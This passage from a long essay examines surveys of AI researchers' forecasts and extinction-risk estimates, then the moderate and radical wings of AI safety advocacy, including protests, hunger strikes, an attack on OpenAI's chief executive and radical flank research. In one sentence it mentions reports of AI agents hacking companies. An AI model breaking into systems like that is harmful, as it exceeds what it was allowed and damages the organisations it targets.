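Interviews give more detail but are even harder to compare. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR AI, draws on interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven agreed to some degree with the story of a takeover by misaligned AI, and two explicitly disagreed. The other eight can't be counted as doubters, because the subject didn't come up in the same way in every interview. Many interviewees criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but nobody from the institute was available to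 be interviewed.

The interviewees were most excited about interpretability, testing models from the outside and governance research, whereas technical research ranked low at the summit. The interviewer asked what would reduce the risk most, while the summit's organisers asked what needed more resources, so the difference is only weak evidence that the community lost faith in technical work within two years. Some interviewees already thought that ignoring policy had been one of the movement's mistakes, so any turn towards politics probably began before 2026.

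### Machine learning researchers over time

There is much better evidence about how beliefs have changed among AI researchers in general, though the results still depend on who is surveyed. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom gave the same questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The group working on AGI gave a median date of 2040 for human-level AI, while the other groups' medians ranged from 2048 to 2050. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares this survey with later ones and describes a consistent shift towards earlier dates, although the figures it gives move from around mid-century to 2061 and then back to 2047.

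AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has the longest consistent series of surveys. According to its *FAQ*, it surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly identical questions. In 2016, respondents gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061, and the preliminary date for 2022 was 2059 (Grace, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, 2022). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reported that the date in the 2023 survey was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys.

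Some of that jump could come from a change in who was surveyed, because AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues in 2023 and only two in 2022. But respondents also gave an earlier date for the full automation of every occupation, 2116 instead of 2164. The 2024 survey seems to show a similar shift, since AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up its results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

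The forecast dates are much less trustworthy than the change in them. In 2023, the dates for automating every occupation and for outperforming people at every task were 69 years apart, although the two sound nearly the same. That gap is about five times as large as the shift in forecasts over the year in which ChatGPT came out. This sensitivity to wording is another reason not to compare the summit's 2033 with AI Impacts' 2047. The summit's organisers asked about automating 90% of roles, and they asked different people, more than two years later.

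Researchers' fear of catastrophe didn't rise along with their expectations. The median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in both 2016 and 2023. In both 2022 and 2023, most respondents put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5% or more. In 2023, between 38% and 51% put it at 10% or more, depending on the question. A median may not reflect small changes when many people pick round numbers like 5% and 10%, but these results show no sign of a large rise.

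### Did the worried researchers reply?

AI Impacts has ties to the AI safety community, and only 15% of the researchers it contacted in 2023 took the survey. If people worried about AI were more likely to respond, the 5% figure would be too high. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective.

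AI Impacts replies that its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that it paid people to take part so that those with no special interest would answer. Its best evidence that enthusiasts for AI safety didn't skew the result is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to machines smarter than people.

An informal poll by AI Impacts suggested that as many as 10% of non-respondents might have skipped the survey because of their opinions. If all of them would have put the risk of extinction below 5%, and the other non-respondents resembled the people who replied, the share of researchers giving 5% or more would fall from about 50% to 46%. The median would then be just below 5%, but a large minority would still consider extinction a serious possibility.

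### A 5% risk and a 3% worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. The University College London team analysed answers from 4,260 AI researchers around the world. Only 3.4% of the answers to "What one thing most worries you about AI?" concerned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse and 8.8% for misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues call this a corrective to the focus on speculative risks.

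The two results are compatible, because a researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI eventually wipes out humanity and still worry most about fake news, which is already here. Worry and severity differed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, where overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth of 24 risks as a top concern but only twentieth for severity.

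The 3.4% who named existential risk also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers. They put "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified "safety" fears (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) in separate categories. Adding these to existential risk gives at most 12% of researchers, since one answer could fall into several categories.

Each team criticises the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts hides researchers' uncertainty by treating them as forecasters and asking them for a probability of extinction. AI Impacts objects that the London survey had a response rate of 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people they analysed were 4.3% of those invited. They collected the answers in June and July 2024, so their March 2026 paper can't show how researchers felt about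 2026 models.

The study of 272 experts offers some support for the summit's main priority. Each expert chose three of the 24 risks as top concerns for 2025–2030, so if they had chosen at random, an average of 12.5% would have picked each risk. Instead, 23.5% chose centralisation of power, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Concern about who controls AI therefore extends beyond the people invited to the summit, though neither survey shows whether it has grown.

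### Employees and safety researchers

In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

Most people at Anthropic don't work on safety, and these questions were about what AI will be able to do, not how dangerous it is, so the answers shouldn't be counted as part of a trend in the safety community's beliefs. Staff may be more optimistic about AI's abilities because they find it so useful. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff said a task took a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of American adults. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to apply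 for a job at an AI company, so staff could already have been more optimistic before they were hired.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, by Severin Field, compares safety researchers directly with others by having them rate the same statements. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 for the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The differences are large, but the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, so there were probably only seven of them. Most came from a single Cambridge fellowship, which also supported the survey.

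Field's figures show how easily a change in who answers a survey can look like a change in beliefs. The average for that statement is 3.1 if safety researchers make up a tenth of the sample and academics the rest, but 2.4 if safety researchers make up half, even though nobody has changed their mind. If a survey spreads through the community's own forums, its average could shift that much between years just because more members shared the link.

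### Asking the same people again

In 2019 Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues invited all 352 people who had answered AI Impacts' 2016 survey to take a new one. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that they could match 49 people's answers across the two surveys. The year by which this group gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2062 to 2076. A new sample of conference authors gave 2060, almost the same as the 2058 that Zhang and colleagues calculated for the whole 2016 sample.

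The researchers surveyed a second time had apparently become more doubtful, while the comparison of fresh samples suggested no change. A difference in wording may explain some of this. The new sample was asked about more than 90% of economically relevant tasks rather than every task, and that easier target should be reached sooner. With the original wording, the new sample might also have shown a shift towards later dates. But the 14-year change among the researchers surveyed twice was not statistically significant, and 49 people are too few to support a firm conclusion. Any doubts researchers had in 2019 had disappeared by 2023.

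Field recorded people's opinions, gave each person one of four short passages at random, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and asked again within minutes. Their views barely moved. Field suspects that experts are sceptical of AI risk because they don't know the research, but this result gives him little support. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were also only slightly less likely to think the risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23), and worried people may simply read more about it. (Field's abstract says that 21% of experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but that figure counts only those who knew it well or fairly well. At least 37% had heard of it.) Only 87 people finished the survey, so he could have missed a modest effect, and reading a short passage is hardly comparable to watching several years of AI progress.

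The clearest recent changes of mind come from people who publish their forecasts. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in response to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, largely because of AI. The group forecasts when there will be an AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it than on the best human team. Daniel Kokotajlo had previously made the group's earliest forecast, a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. Now every member thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

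Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected similar revisions, including one by Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and now thought AI might take over within six to 12 months. These are real changes of mind, since the same people had previously given later dates. But people who haven't changed their forecasts have less reason to say so, and Mowshowitz also found many sceptics. Nobody knows how far the median summit attendee's forecast would now move from 2033.

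A regular panel avoids that problem because everyone answers on schedule, whether or not they have news. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel that will survey AI experts, superforecasters and the public for three years. The results should show whether experts in general are changing their minds, but not whether the AI safety community is.

The shift towards earlier dates is therefore the only change in belief with good evidence behind it, both among AI researchers since 2022 and among some well-known forecasters in 2026. It is plausible that the community's fears have shifted from misaligned AI to people who misuse AI to seize power, but the evidence comes from questions that the summit's organisers asked only once. The community's estimate of the overall risk could have risen or fallen since 2021.

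The regular surveys of effective altruists and LessWrong readers repeat some questions from year to year, but many respondents don't work on AI safety, and a different set of readers replies each time. A change in the yearly average may therefore reflect who replied rather than a change in anyone's beliefs. Comparing the answers of people who replied more than once would remove this effect, as would sending the summit's questions to the same 59 people again.

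## The moderate and radical wings

The field's leaders ranked advocacy above technical research when the organisers of the February 2026 summit asked them what needed more resources. Advocates disagree about what to ask for and how far to go to get it. Some brief members of parliament, while others block the doors of AI companies until police remove them.

A group can be radical in its demands and moderate in its tactics, or the reverse. Demands range from voluntary standards, through binding rules and a pause, to a permanent ban. Tactics range from research and advice, through lobbying and legal protest, to nonviolent civil disobedience.

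### Who asks for what, and how

| Group | Demand | Main tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at AI companies | Voluntary standards | Research and advice |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | No single demand; studies both standards and binding rules | Research and advice |
| Center for AI Safety | Binding rules | Research, public statements, lobbying |
| Future of Life Institute | Binding rules; a six-month pause in its 2023 letter | Open letters, lobbying |
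| ControlAI | Binding rules, including a ban on superintelligence | Lobbying, advertising |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | An international ban on superintelligence | Advice, lobbying, a popular book |
| PauseAI | A pause, under a binding treaty | Legal protest, letters to politicians |
| PauseAI US | A pause | Legal protest, lobbying |
| Stop AI | A permanent ban on artificial general intelligence | Civil disobedience |

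These placements are approximate. The first row describes what company staff can ask for in their jobs, which may be much less than they want.

ControlAI is the most professional of the campaigning groups, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* (November 2025). It grew out of Conjecture, an AI start-up, and once hired a blimp to fly over the British government's AI safety summit. It concentrates on persuading politicians and holds no demonstrations. But it is very critical of the AI safety establishment, especially Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which is Transformer's main funder.

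PauseAI combines a radical demand with moderate tactics. It wants governments to stop companies from training more powerful general AI systems, everywhere at once. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, it organises marches, helps people write to their representatives and bars its members from any illegal activity.

Da Rui and Fournes set out PauseAI's case for itself in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They borrow four roles from the movement strategist Bill Moyer. Citizens treat the problem as a normal thing to worry about, change agents organise them, reformers work inside institutions, and rebels use defiance to force the issue onto the agenda. They call PauseAI a change agent and say its protests are meant to show politicians how many people care. They class the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as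 a reformer even though its demand is at least as strong as PauseAI's, so Moyer's roles describe only a group's tactics.

PauseAI's demand also looks less radical when examined closely. For a march in February 2026, it asked the heads of AI companies to say they would support a pause if every other developer paused too and independent auditors verified it. A chief executive could agree to this without changing anything that day. PauseAI had already counted "one down, two to go", apparently counting Demis Hassabis as persuaded, since it named the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI as the two it still had to persuade. Its larger aim, that nobody should build superintelligence until people know how to control it, is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares want.

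Michaël Trazzi had asked for nearly the same thing in September 2025, when he went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices. He wanted Hassabis to say that DeepMind would stop developing its most advanced models if the other major companies agreed to stop too. He and the marchers differed mainly in tactics. A hunger strike is legal but much more drastic than a march, so legality is only a rough guide to how radical a tactic is.

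### The split over illegal action

The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023, adopting the idea of a pause from the Future of Life Institute's open letter. Maxime Fournes now runs the international organisation, and Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher, leads the British group. Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare campaigner, leads PauseAI US, a separate organisation. Elmore and Miller both came from the AI safety and effective altruism communities, though Elmore has become increasingly critical of them.

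Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. PauseAI says they did so because its leaders had refused to let them carry out illegal protests. That is one side's account of the split, but it fits what Stop AI did next. In February 2025 police arrested three of its protesters, including Reichstadter, for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. Later that year someone from San Francisco's public defender's office jumped on stage at an event to serve Sam Altman with a subpoena for the protesters' trial.

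Stop AI treated much of the AI safety community as an enemy too. One of its protesters interrupted an effective altruism conference and called the chair of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust a murderer. The trust helps choose the company's board. The group also criticised Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide ban. Its best-known supporter was Émile Torres, the critic of effective altruism. Torres had warned that AI safety advocates might turn to violence, and mostly blamed Yudkowsky's writing for the danger.

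### Hunger strikes

On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, taking only electrolytes and vitamins, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began their own hunger strikes outside DeepMind. Trazzi had once attended a short PauseAI protest and found it too easy to ignore. He told Transformer that pressuring a company meant coming every day and "actually being annoying".

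Trazzi stopped after a week and Reichstadter after 30 days. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports that they got plenty of press coverage but no response from Anthropic or DeepMind.

Critics in the community objected that no company would give in to a few outsiders, and that a hunger strike could make the strikers' views look more marginal because it doesn't explain why AI is dangerous. A commenter on the forum post *Action is better than inaction* replied that the movement needs people doing research but could also use a few hunger strikers, whose impact might be especially high because so few people were willing to join them. The strikes drew attention, but they had not produced a statement from Hassabis by the time they ended, and it is hard to know whether they contributed to anything he said afterwards.

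### The threat against OpenAI

On 21 November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Stop AI announced that one of its senior members had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted another member who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. The group had warned the authorities and the AI companies because it feared he might attack OpenAI's staff. Both Stop AI and Torres denounced his actions.

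PauseAI US declared that it "does not work with StopAI and has not since StopAI was founded". But Transformer points out that a man who went on to join StopAI had helped organise a PauseAI protest in 2024. PauseAI bans illegal protest, but an official with no particular interest in the movement could easily miss the difference between the two groups.

Organisations with milder tactics have had similar trouble. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired the podcaster John Sherman as director of public engagement. It quickly parted with him after it emerged that he had once said burning down AI labs was the proper reaction to the risks. He soon started his own organisation.

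### Violence and escalation in 2026

On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a firebomb at Altman's house. Prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that police found a manifesto calling for the killing of AI executives and investors. Five days later a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby behind an employee and told a guard that somebody was going to kill one of the company's leaders. San Francisco police responded to several other threats against staff at OpenAI and Anthropic.

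Detectives investigated whether the Texas man had help and tried to identify a woman who had telephoned his hotel (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). At a court appearance in July, a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, and details emerged about his mental health (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). A charge against one man is poor evidence about any campaign group, but opponents of AI safety can still cite it.

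PauseAI has tried to keep its distance from anything of this kind. Da Rui and Fournes write that they are wary of the "occasionally violence-infused ethos" of wider opposition to AI, and that PauseAI won't ally with anyone it expects to foster violence.

Civil disobedience meanwhile spread beyond the handful of people who started it. Thirteen students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours in August before police removed them, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026). On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people demonstrated outside its headquarters. Pho (2026) reports in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* that police handcuffed at least four of them, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors.

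The protesters wanted more government intervention and a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* (2026). This ban is narrower than the permanent ban on artificial general intelligence that Stop AI demands, but the protesters used the tactic that had led to the split between Stop AI and PauseAI.

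Four days later Elliot Callender, who is 22, began a hunger strike at the same building. He listed eight conditions and promised to stop if any one of them was met, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). One was for Anthropic to warn people that AI might kill everyone. Others were for it to stop training AI and to spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, according to Davis (2026) in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*. Anthropic's leaders have been warning about catastrophe for years, so the company could give that warning far more easily than it could meet the other conditions.

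Callender was still fasting on 2 December, his tenth day. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) notes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates think the problem is and how open they are to drastic measures. The median leader at the February summit put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment this century at 25%, yet very few people in the field have risked arrest. They could still be sincere, since someone who believes the 25% figure might expect a blockade to make things worse, or think it wrong to break the law whatever the stakes.

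### How big is the campaigning wing?

The first PauseAI UK protest, outside DeepMind in 2023, had two people. Miller told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that Alistair Stewart organised it and Miller was the only other person there. According to a PauseAI (2026) press release, more than 300 people marched through London on 28 February 2026, in what PauseAI called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. *One year of PauseAI UK* gives the number as around 300.

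*Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that PauseAI's rally on 21 November 2026 drew around 1,000 people. This figure needs more caution because it comes from a small AI news site, and Mills doesn't say who counted or where the rally took place. PauseAI itself called it its largest rally. If the figures of 300 and 1,000 are about right, attendance at PauseAI's biggest events doubled roughly every five months between the two events, whereas McAleese's totals for the whole field doubled about every two years. But one large rally after a news event isn't enough to establish a trend.

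In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could soon wipe out humanity. Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days, Foot reports. Signing up takes much less time than attending a rally. Even if only 20,000 people signed up, at most one in 20 of them came to the November rally.

A few people give far more than an afternoon to campaigning. Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer interviewed in Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, had started studying biology alongside her astrophysics degree because she hoped to extend human life. She put her studies on hold to campaign, and helped organise an emergency protest after Coxon resigned. Subscribers to the Extropians' mailing list would have recognised her hopes. PauseAI says most of its members consider themselves techno-optimists, and one reader of Transformer's guide complained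 that calling the group "anti-AI" misrepresented it.

PauseAI operates in more than 15 countries and spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, to mid-2026. In August, METR offered a cyberforensics specialist up to about the same amount for one year. Leading the Future, one of PauseAI's opponents, is a network of political action committees that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. It started in August 2025 with over $100 million.

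The radical wing is even smaller if it is defined by its tactics. The public record of its civil disobedience consists of at most a few dozen arrests and removals, and many of the 100 people outside Anthropic did not block anything. The wing is much larger if it is defined by its demands, because it then includes PauseAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and everyone who signed up in September.

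### The case for a mass movement

Da Rui and Fournes think AI safety has plenty of good policy proposals but too few voters asking for them. They imagine an expert from ControlAI briefing a member of the European Parliament. The briefing convinces her, but she does nothing, because acting would mean fighting an industry that her government is courting, and none of her constituents have written to her about extinction. If they had been writing to her for six months, she would have enough political support to act on the same arguments.

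The story has some basis in experience. At a PauseAI conference in Brussels in February 2026, the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group but asked for more public support, though a politician might say that to be polite. Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, compares politicians with fund managers, who are safe as long as they make the same bets as everyone else. A visible movement would leave politicians who worry about AI less isolated.

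On this theory, campaigners don't all need to be good at explaining AI. Da Rui and Fournes rely on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that politicians look for worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Experts can supply the arguments, and a clumsy letter still shows that a voter cared enough to write. Da Rui and Fournes also argue that a movement has to exist before it is needed, because a crisis may leave only a short time to secure a treaty. The surge in September is decent evidence for this. Thousands of worried people had an organisation to join, and campaigners were at the gates of Downing Street within days. The surge is weaker evidence that campaigning creates concern, since Coxon's warning and reports of AI agents hacking companies seem to have caused most of it.

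Elmore told a podcast in 2024 that AI safety didn't produce a movement like this sooner because people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". She said PauseAI US's protests were often very small as a result. If she is right, a mass movement would have to recruit most of its members from outside the AI safety community. Her colleague Felix de Simone wants to do that by welcoming anyone who supports a pause, whatever their reasons. Another lesson he draws from climate campaigning is that activists shouldn't trust an industry or let it set the narrative. He thinks some AI safety people still divide the companies into good guys and bad guys, even though they are all in the same race.

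Miller takes hope from the campaign against the British slave trade, which combined lobbying with popular support and beat an industry deeply embedded in the economy. That campaign took 20 years to end the trade and about 30 more to end slavery. Campaigners who expect dangerous AI by 2033 would need to win much faster.

### The case against one

The best-known attack on this plan is *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, which the researcher Anton Leicht published in September 2025. Leicht doesn't deny that public opinion matters, but he thinks organisers would spoil it.

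His first worry is that useful AI policy keeps changing. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a rule for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, would have been stuck with an unworkable demand within a couple of years. Experts can drop an outdated proposal quickly, but members who joined to support it may see the change as a betrayal. Other campaigns can justify a change with an outside measure. Road safety campaigners, for example, could show that people were still dying on the roads each time they moved on, from seat belts to car design to speed limits. AI safety campaigners have no comparable measure, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction.

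Da Rui and Fournes accept that a movement can't rally behind a carefully hedged list of policies, but they conclude that it needs one clear demand. "Pause until it's safe" also goes out of date less easily than a limit set as a number of arithmetic operations. They add that a pause is only a means of preventing catastrophe, and that they would back a better one if it came along. Leicht could fairly reply that even if they found it easy to switch, their members might not.

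Leicht also expects other causes to take over. Most people who are angry about AI are angry about jobs, the environment or big technology companies, so a large movement would have to appeal to them, and their concerns could gradually replace the original one. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, shares this fear. His example is data centres' water use, where the two sides can't agree even about the facts.

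The London marches give Leicht some support. In February, Fournes told the crowd, "We do not agree on everything," before listing safety, ethics, labour, democracy, art and human dignity among their concerns (Transformer, *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*). Pull the Plug, which helped to organise that march, held another with Extinction Rebellion on 5 December. Hundreds marched with giant puppets of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg to oppose AI's dominance over ordinary people's lives (Murden, 2026, *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*). Data centres' energy use was a prominent theme. But Leicht's prediction was about what happens to PauseAI's own demand, which the group has so far kept while working with these others.

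Leicht's most original argument is about what politicians infer from protest. He argues that they pay attention to 5,000 activists because a much larger number of people may quietly agree. If politicians learn that donors paid to assemble the activists, they will stop treating the protest as evidence of public opinion, and may then dismiss genuine public concern as well. His main example is the Senate's 2025 vote to reject a ban on state AI laws, in which he thinks populist opposition mattered because it was plainly authentic. This is a better argument against secretly funded campaigns than against PauseAI, which publishes its budget and appeals for money in public. But officials in the Trump administration may not care about that distinction. According to Leicht, they were already tracking AI safety money and dismissing advice they could link to it.

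Finally, he expects the movement's worst moments to damage everyone who works on AI safety. He accepts that radicals can help moderates, as research on other movements suggests, but only if people can clearly tell the two apart. He doubts people could do so when the same donors fund both. The lockdown at OpenAI, about two months after he wrote this, confirmed that activists could embarrass the whole field, but not that this changed any politician's mind.

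Leicht wants many small organisations, each speaking for a particular group, instead of one movement. He admires Encode, a youth organisation that worked on legislation against AI-generated sexual images of children, and suggests similar groups for workers and artists. Their narrower aims would be harder to hijack, and a scandal at one would do little harm to the others. However, a coalition of artists, workers and parents is unlikely to ask for an international treaty on superintelligence, which PauseAI considers essential.

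### Does being a moderate make people think better?

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defends working as a moderate on different grounds. He works on fairly cheap precautions that AI companies might adopt, so he has to convince people who know a lot about AI and will notice if he is wrong. Radicals trying to win over the public face much less of this correction, because a simple and slightly false argument may spread better than an accurate one. He finds that radicals often think of the companies as faceless villains and take little interest in how they work. He accepts that moderates have their own bias, since people who work closely with companies may become too friendly towards them.

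Several people objected to his picture of radicals, and one called it a caricature. A PauseAI volunteer who had left a career in machine learning pointed to a recent campaign against Google DeepMind over specific testing commitments, and said its organisers had thought about how the company's staff would feel. Someone else asked why a person couldn't donate to PauseAI, or attend its milder protests, and still care what well-informed people at Anthropic thought of their reasoning. The volunteer agreed that this was partly possible, but admitted that he struggled to have two-way conversations with people at the labs.

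Shlegeris's argument is about audiences, so it applies more to tactics than to demands. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who tries to persuade government scientists to ban superintelligence will face plenty of informed criticism, while someone who campaigns on the street for a mild transparency law won't. The argument also matters less for a movement with a division of labour, because its experts can check the facts while its organisers bring people out to protest, provided the organisers listen to the experts.

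The usual complaint against moderates is that being reasonable wins them little. Activists often cite SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required fairly modest precautions. AI companies fought it anyway, and the governor vetoed it. If the industry resists small demands as hard as large ones, moderates gain little by asking for less.

### Which claims could be tested?

Much of this dispute is about cause and effect, and some of it would be cheap to investigate. PauseAI could test its central claim by choosing half of Britain's 650 MPs at random and asking supporters to write only to them. It could then compare how many MPs in each half went on to ask a parliamentary question about AI risk. Suppose 10% did so without letters and 15% did with them. The standard error of the difference would be

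$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10\times 0.90}{325}+\frac{0.15\times 0.85}{325}}\approx 0.026,$$

so a gap of five percentage points would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The test could detect a large effect, and a null result would be awkward for anyone who claims that letters transform a politician's incentives. MPs talk to each other, which would blur the comparison somewhat.

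A similar experiment could test Leicht's claim about paid organisers. Researchers could show legislative staff identical letters from constituents, tell half the staff that a campaign with large donors had encouraged the letters, and ask all of them how much public concern they thought there was. Researchers could also ask officials which group blocked OpenAI's doors, to find out whether they can tell the groups apart.

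Drift would take longer to measure, because somebody would have to ask marchers every year why they came and which policies would satisfy them. The composition effect would be a serious problem, since when a group gains tens of thousands of supporters in a few days, the newcomers' answers could easily outweigh everyone else's.

One way to test Shlegeris's claim is to have people from both wings forecast the same events, such as which safety measures each company will adopt within a year. Moderates might do better because talking to companies improves their judgement, or only because it gives them inside information, so some questions should cover subjects on which neither wing has any. Tracking the forecasts of people who switch wings would be better still, since careful thinkers may simply prefer moderate work.

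People who agree on every fact could still disagree about whether Reichstadter is entitled to block a door, or whether PauseAI should refuse an ally whose tactics work.

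## What experiments show about radical flanks

Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates, as long as people can tell the two apart. The sociologist Herbert Haines was the first to study this idea systematically, and he called it the radical flank effect. Haines, in *Radical Flank Effects*, describes it as the good or bad impact of radicals' actions on moderates' reputation and effectiveness. If $S$ is support for the moderate group, the effect is

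$$S_{\text{radicals present}} - S_{\text{radicals absent}}.$$

A positive result means the radicals help. The result can depend on whose support $S$ measures, since radicals might send donors to the moderates while making officials less willing to meet anyone from the movement. Support for the moderates also differs from support for their policies. An environmental charity could gain members while the carbon tax it wants becomes less popular.

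### Donations to the civil rights movement

Haines studied how much money seven American civil rights organisations received from 1952 to 1970 from outside sources, such as individuals, churches, trade unions, foundations and the government. The most moderate was the National Urban League, and the most radical was the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). According to Waging Nonviolence's *Radical tactics are likely to help the climate movement, not hurt it* (2022), outside funding rose to about five to seven times its initial level around the peak of radical action in the early 1960s, and moderate groups received most of the new money. After 1965 the income of SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality, the two most radical groups, generally fell. Haines concluded that the radicals had increased the moderates' funding, contrary to the popular view that they had provoked a white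 backlash.

Some funders did prefer the moderates. The Rockefeller Archive Center reports that the Ford Foundation's largest civil rights grants in the late 1960s went to the National Urban League and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), and that a Ford officer spoke of favouring "rational" action.

The figures are weak evidence for this story, though. Morgan (1990) points out in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* that 46% of the outside income is estimated or missing. She also notes that Haines credits the Black Panthers and the Black Muslims with making moderates more acceptable, but leaves both out of his income data. Even complete accounts would not show how radicals affected donations, because nobody knows what donors would have given the NAACP if SNCC had never existed. Donors may simply have cared more about civil rights as the decade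 went on.

Haines also looked at how officials responded. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during a racial crisis, and both laws met longstanding demands of the NAACP and the Urban League. He took this as a sign that the government, faced with two sets of demands, chose the milder one. But here too, Congress might have acted without pressure from radicals.

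### How radicals could help or hurt

Radicals could help moderate groups in their movement through contrast. Someone who has just read about activists throwing stones may find a group that organises petitions more reasonable than before. Radicals could also hurt the moderates, if the same reader decides that everyone in the movement is dangerous.

The attention that radical protests attract can help or hurt a cause. When Just Stop Oil activists threw soup at a Van Gogh painting, the protest got nearly 50 million views on Twitter, according to Waging Nonviolence. A moderate group could hardly have bought that much publicity. But coverage may focus on the protest itself instead of its demands. University of Hamburg's *Study of the month* describes an analysis of German news which found that stories about Last Generation, known for gluing its members to roads, dealt mainly with extremism and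 crime, while stories about the more moderate Fridays for Future usually discussed its demands.

Radical protest can harm a movement by provoking repression, which surveys of public opinion don't measure. After Extinction Rebellion and Insulate Britain blockaded roads, the British government brought in a policing bill that raised the potential penalties for nonviolent protesters, including those who had not joined a blockade. Elizabeth Tompkins, in *A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns* (2015), examined campaigns for goals such as overthrowing a government. According to *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024), Tompkins linked violent wings to more repression of moderates as well as radicals.

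Researchers can't easily separate these mechanisms, or even tell cause from effect, by studying history. Activists sometimes turn to drastic tactics because a moderate rival is getting all the support, which would make the radicals look like the cause of the moderates' success. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers choose at random who reads about radicals.

### Radical tactics or radical demands?

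Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran one experiment on animal rights with 1,116 Americans and another on climate change with 1,656. Each participant read about one group and then a second, moderate group that was the same for everyone. The first group had radical or moderate tactics and radical or moderate demands, with all four combinations tested.

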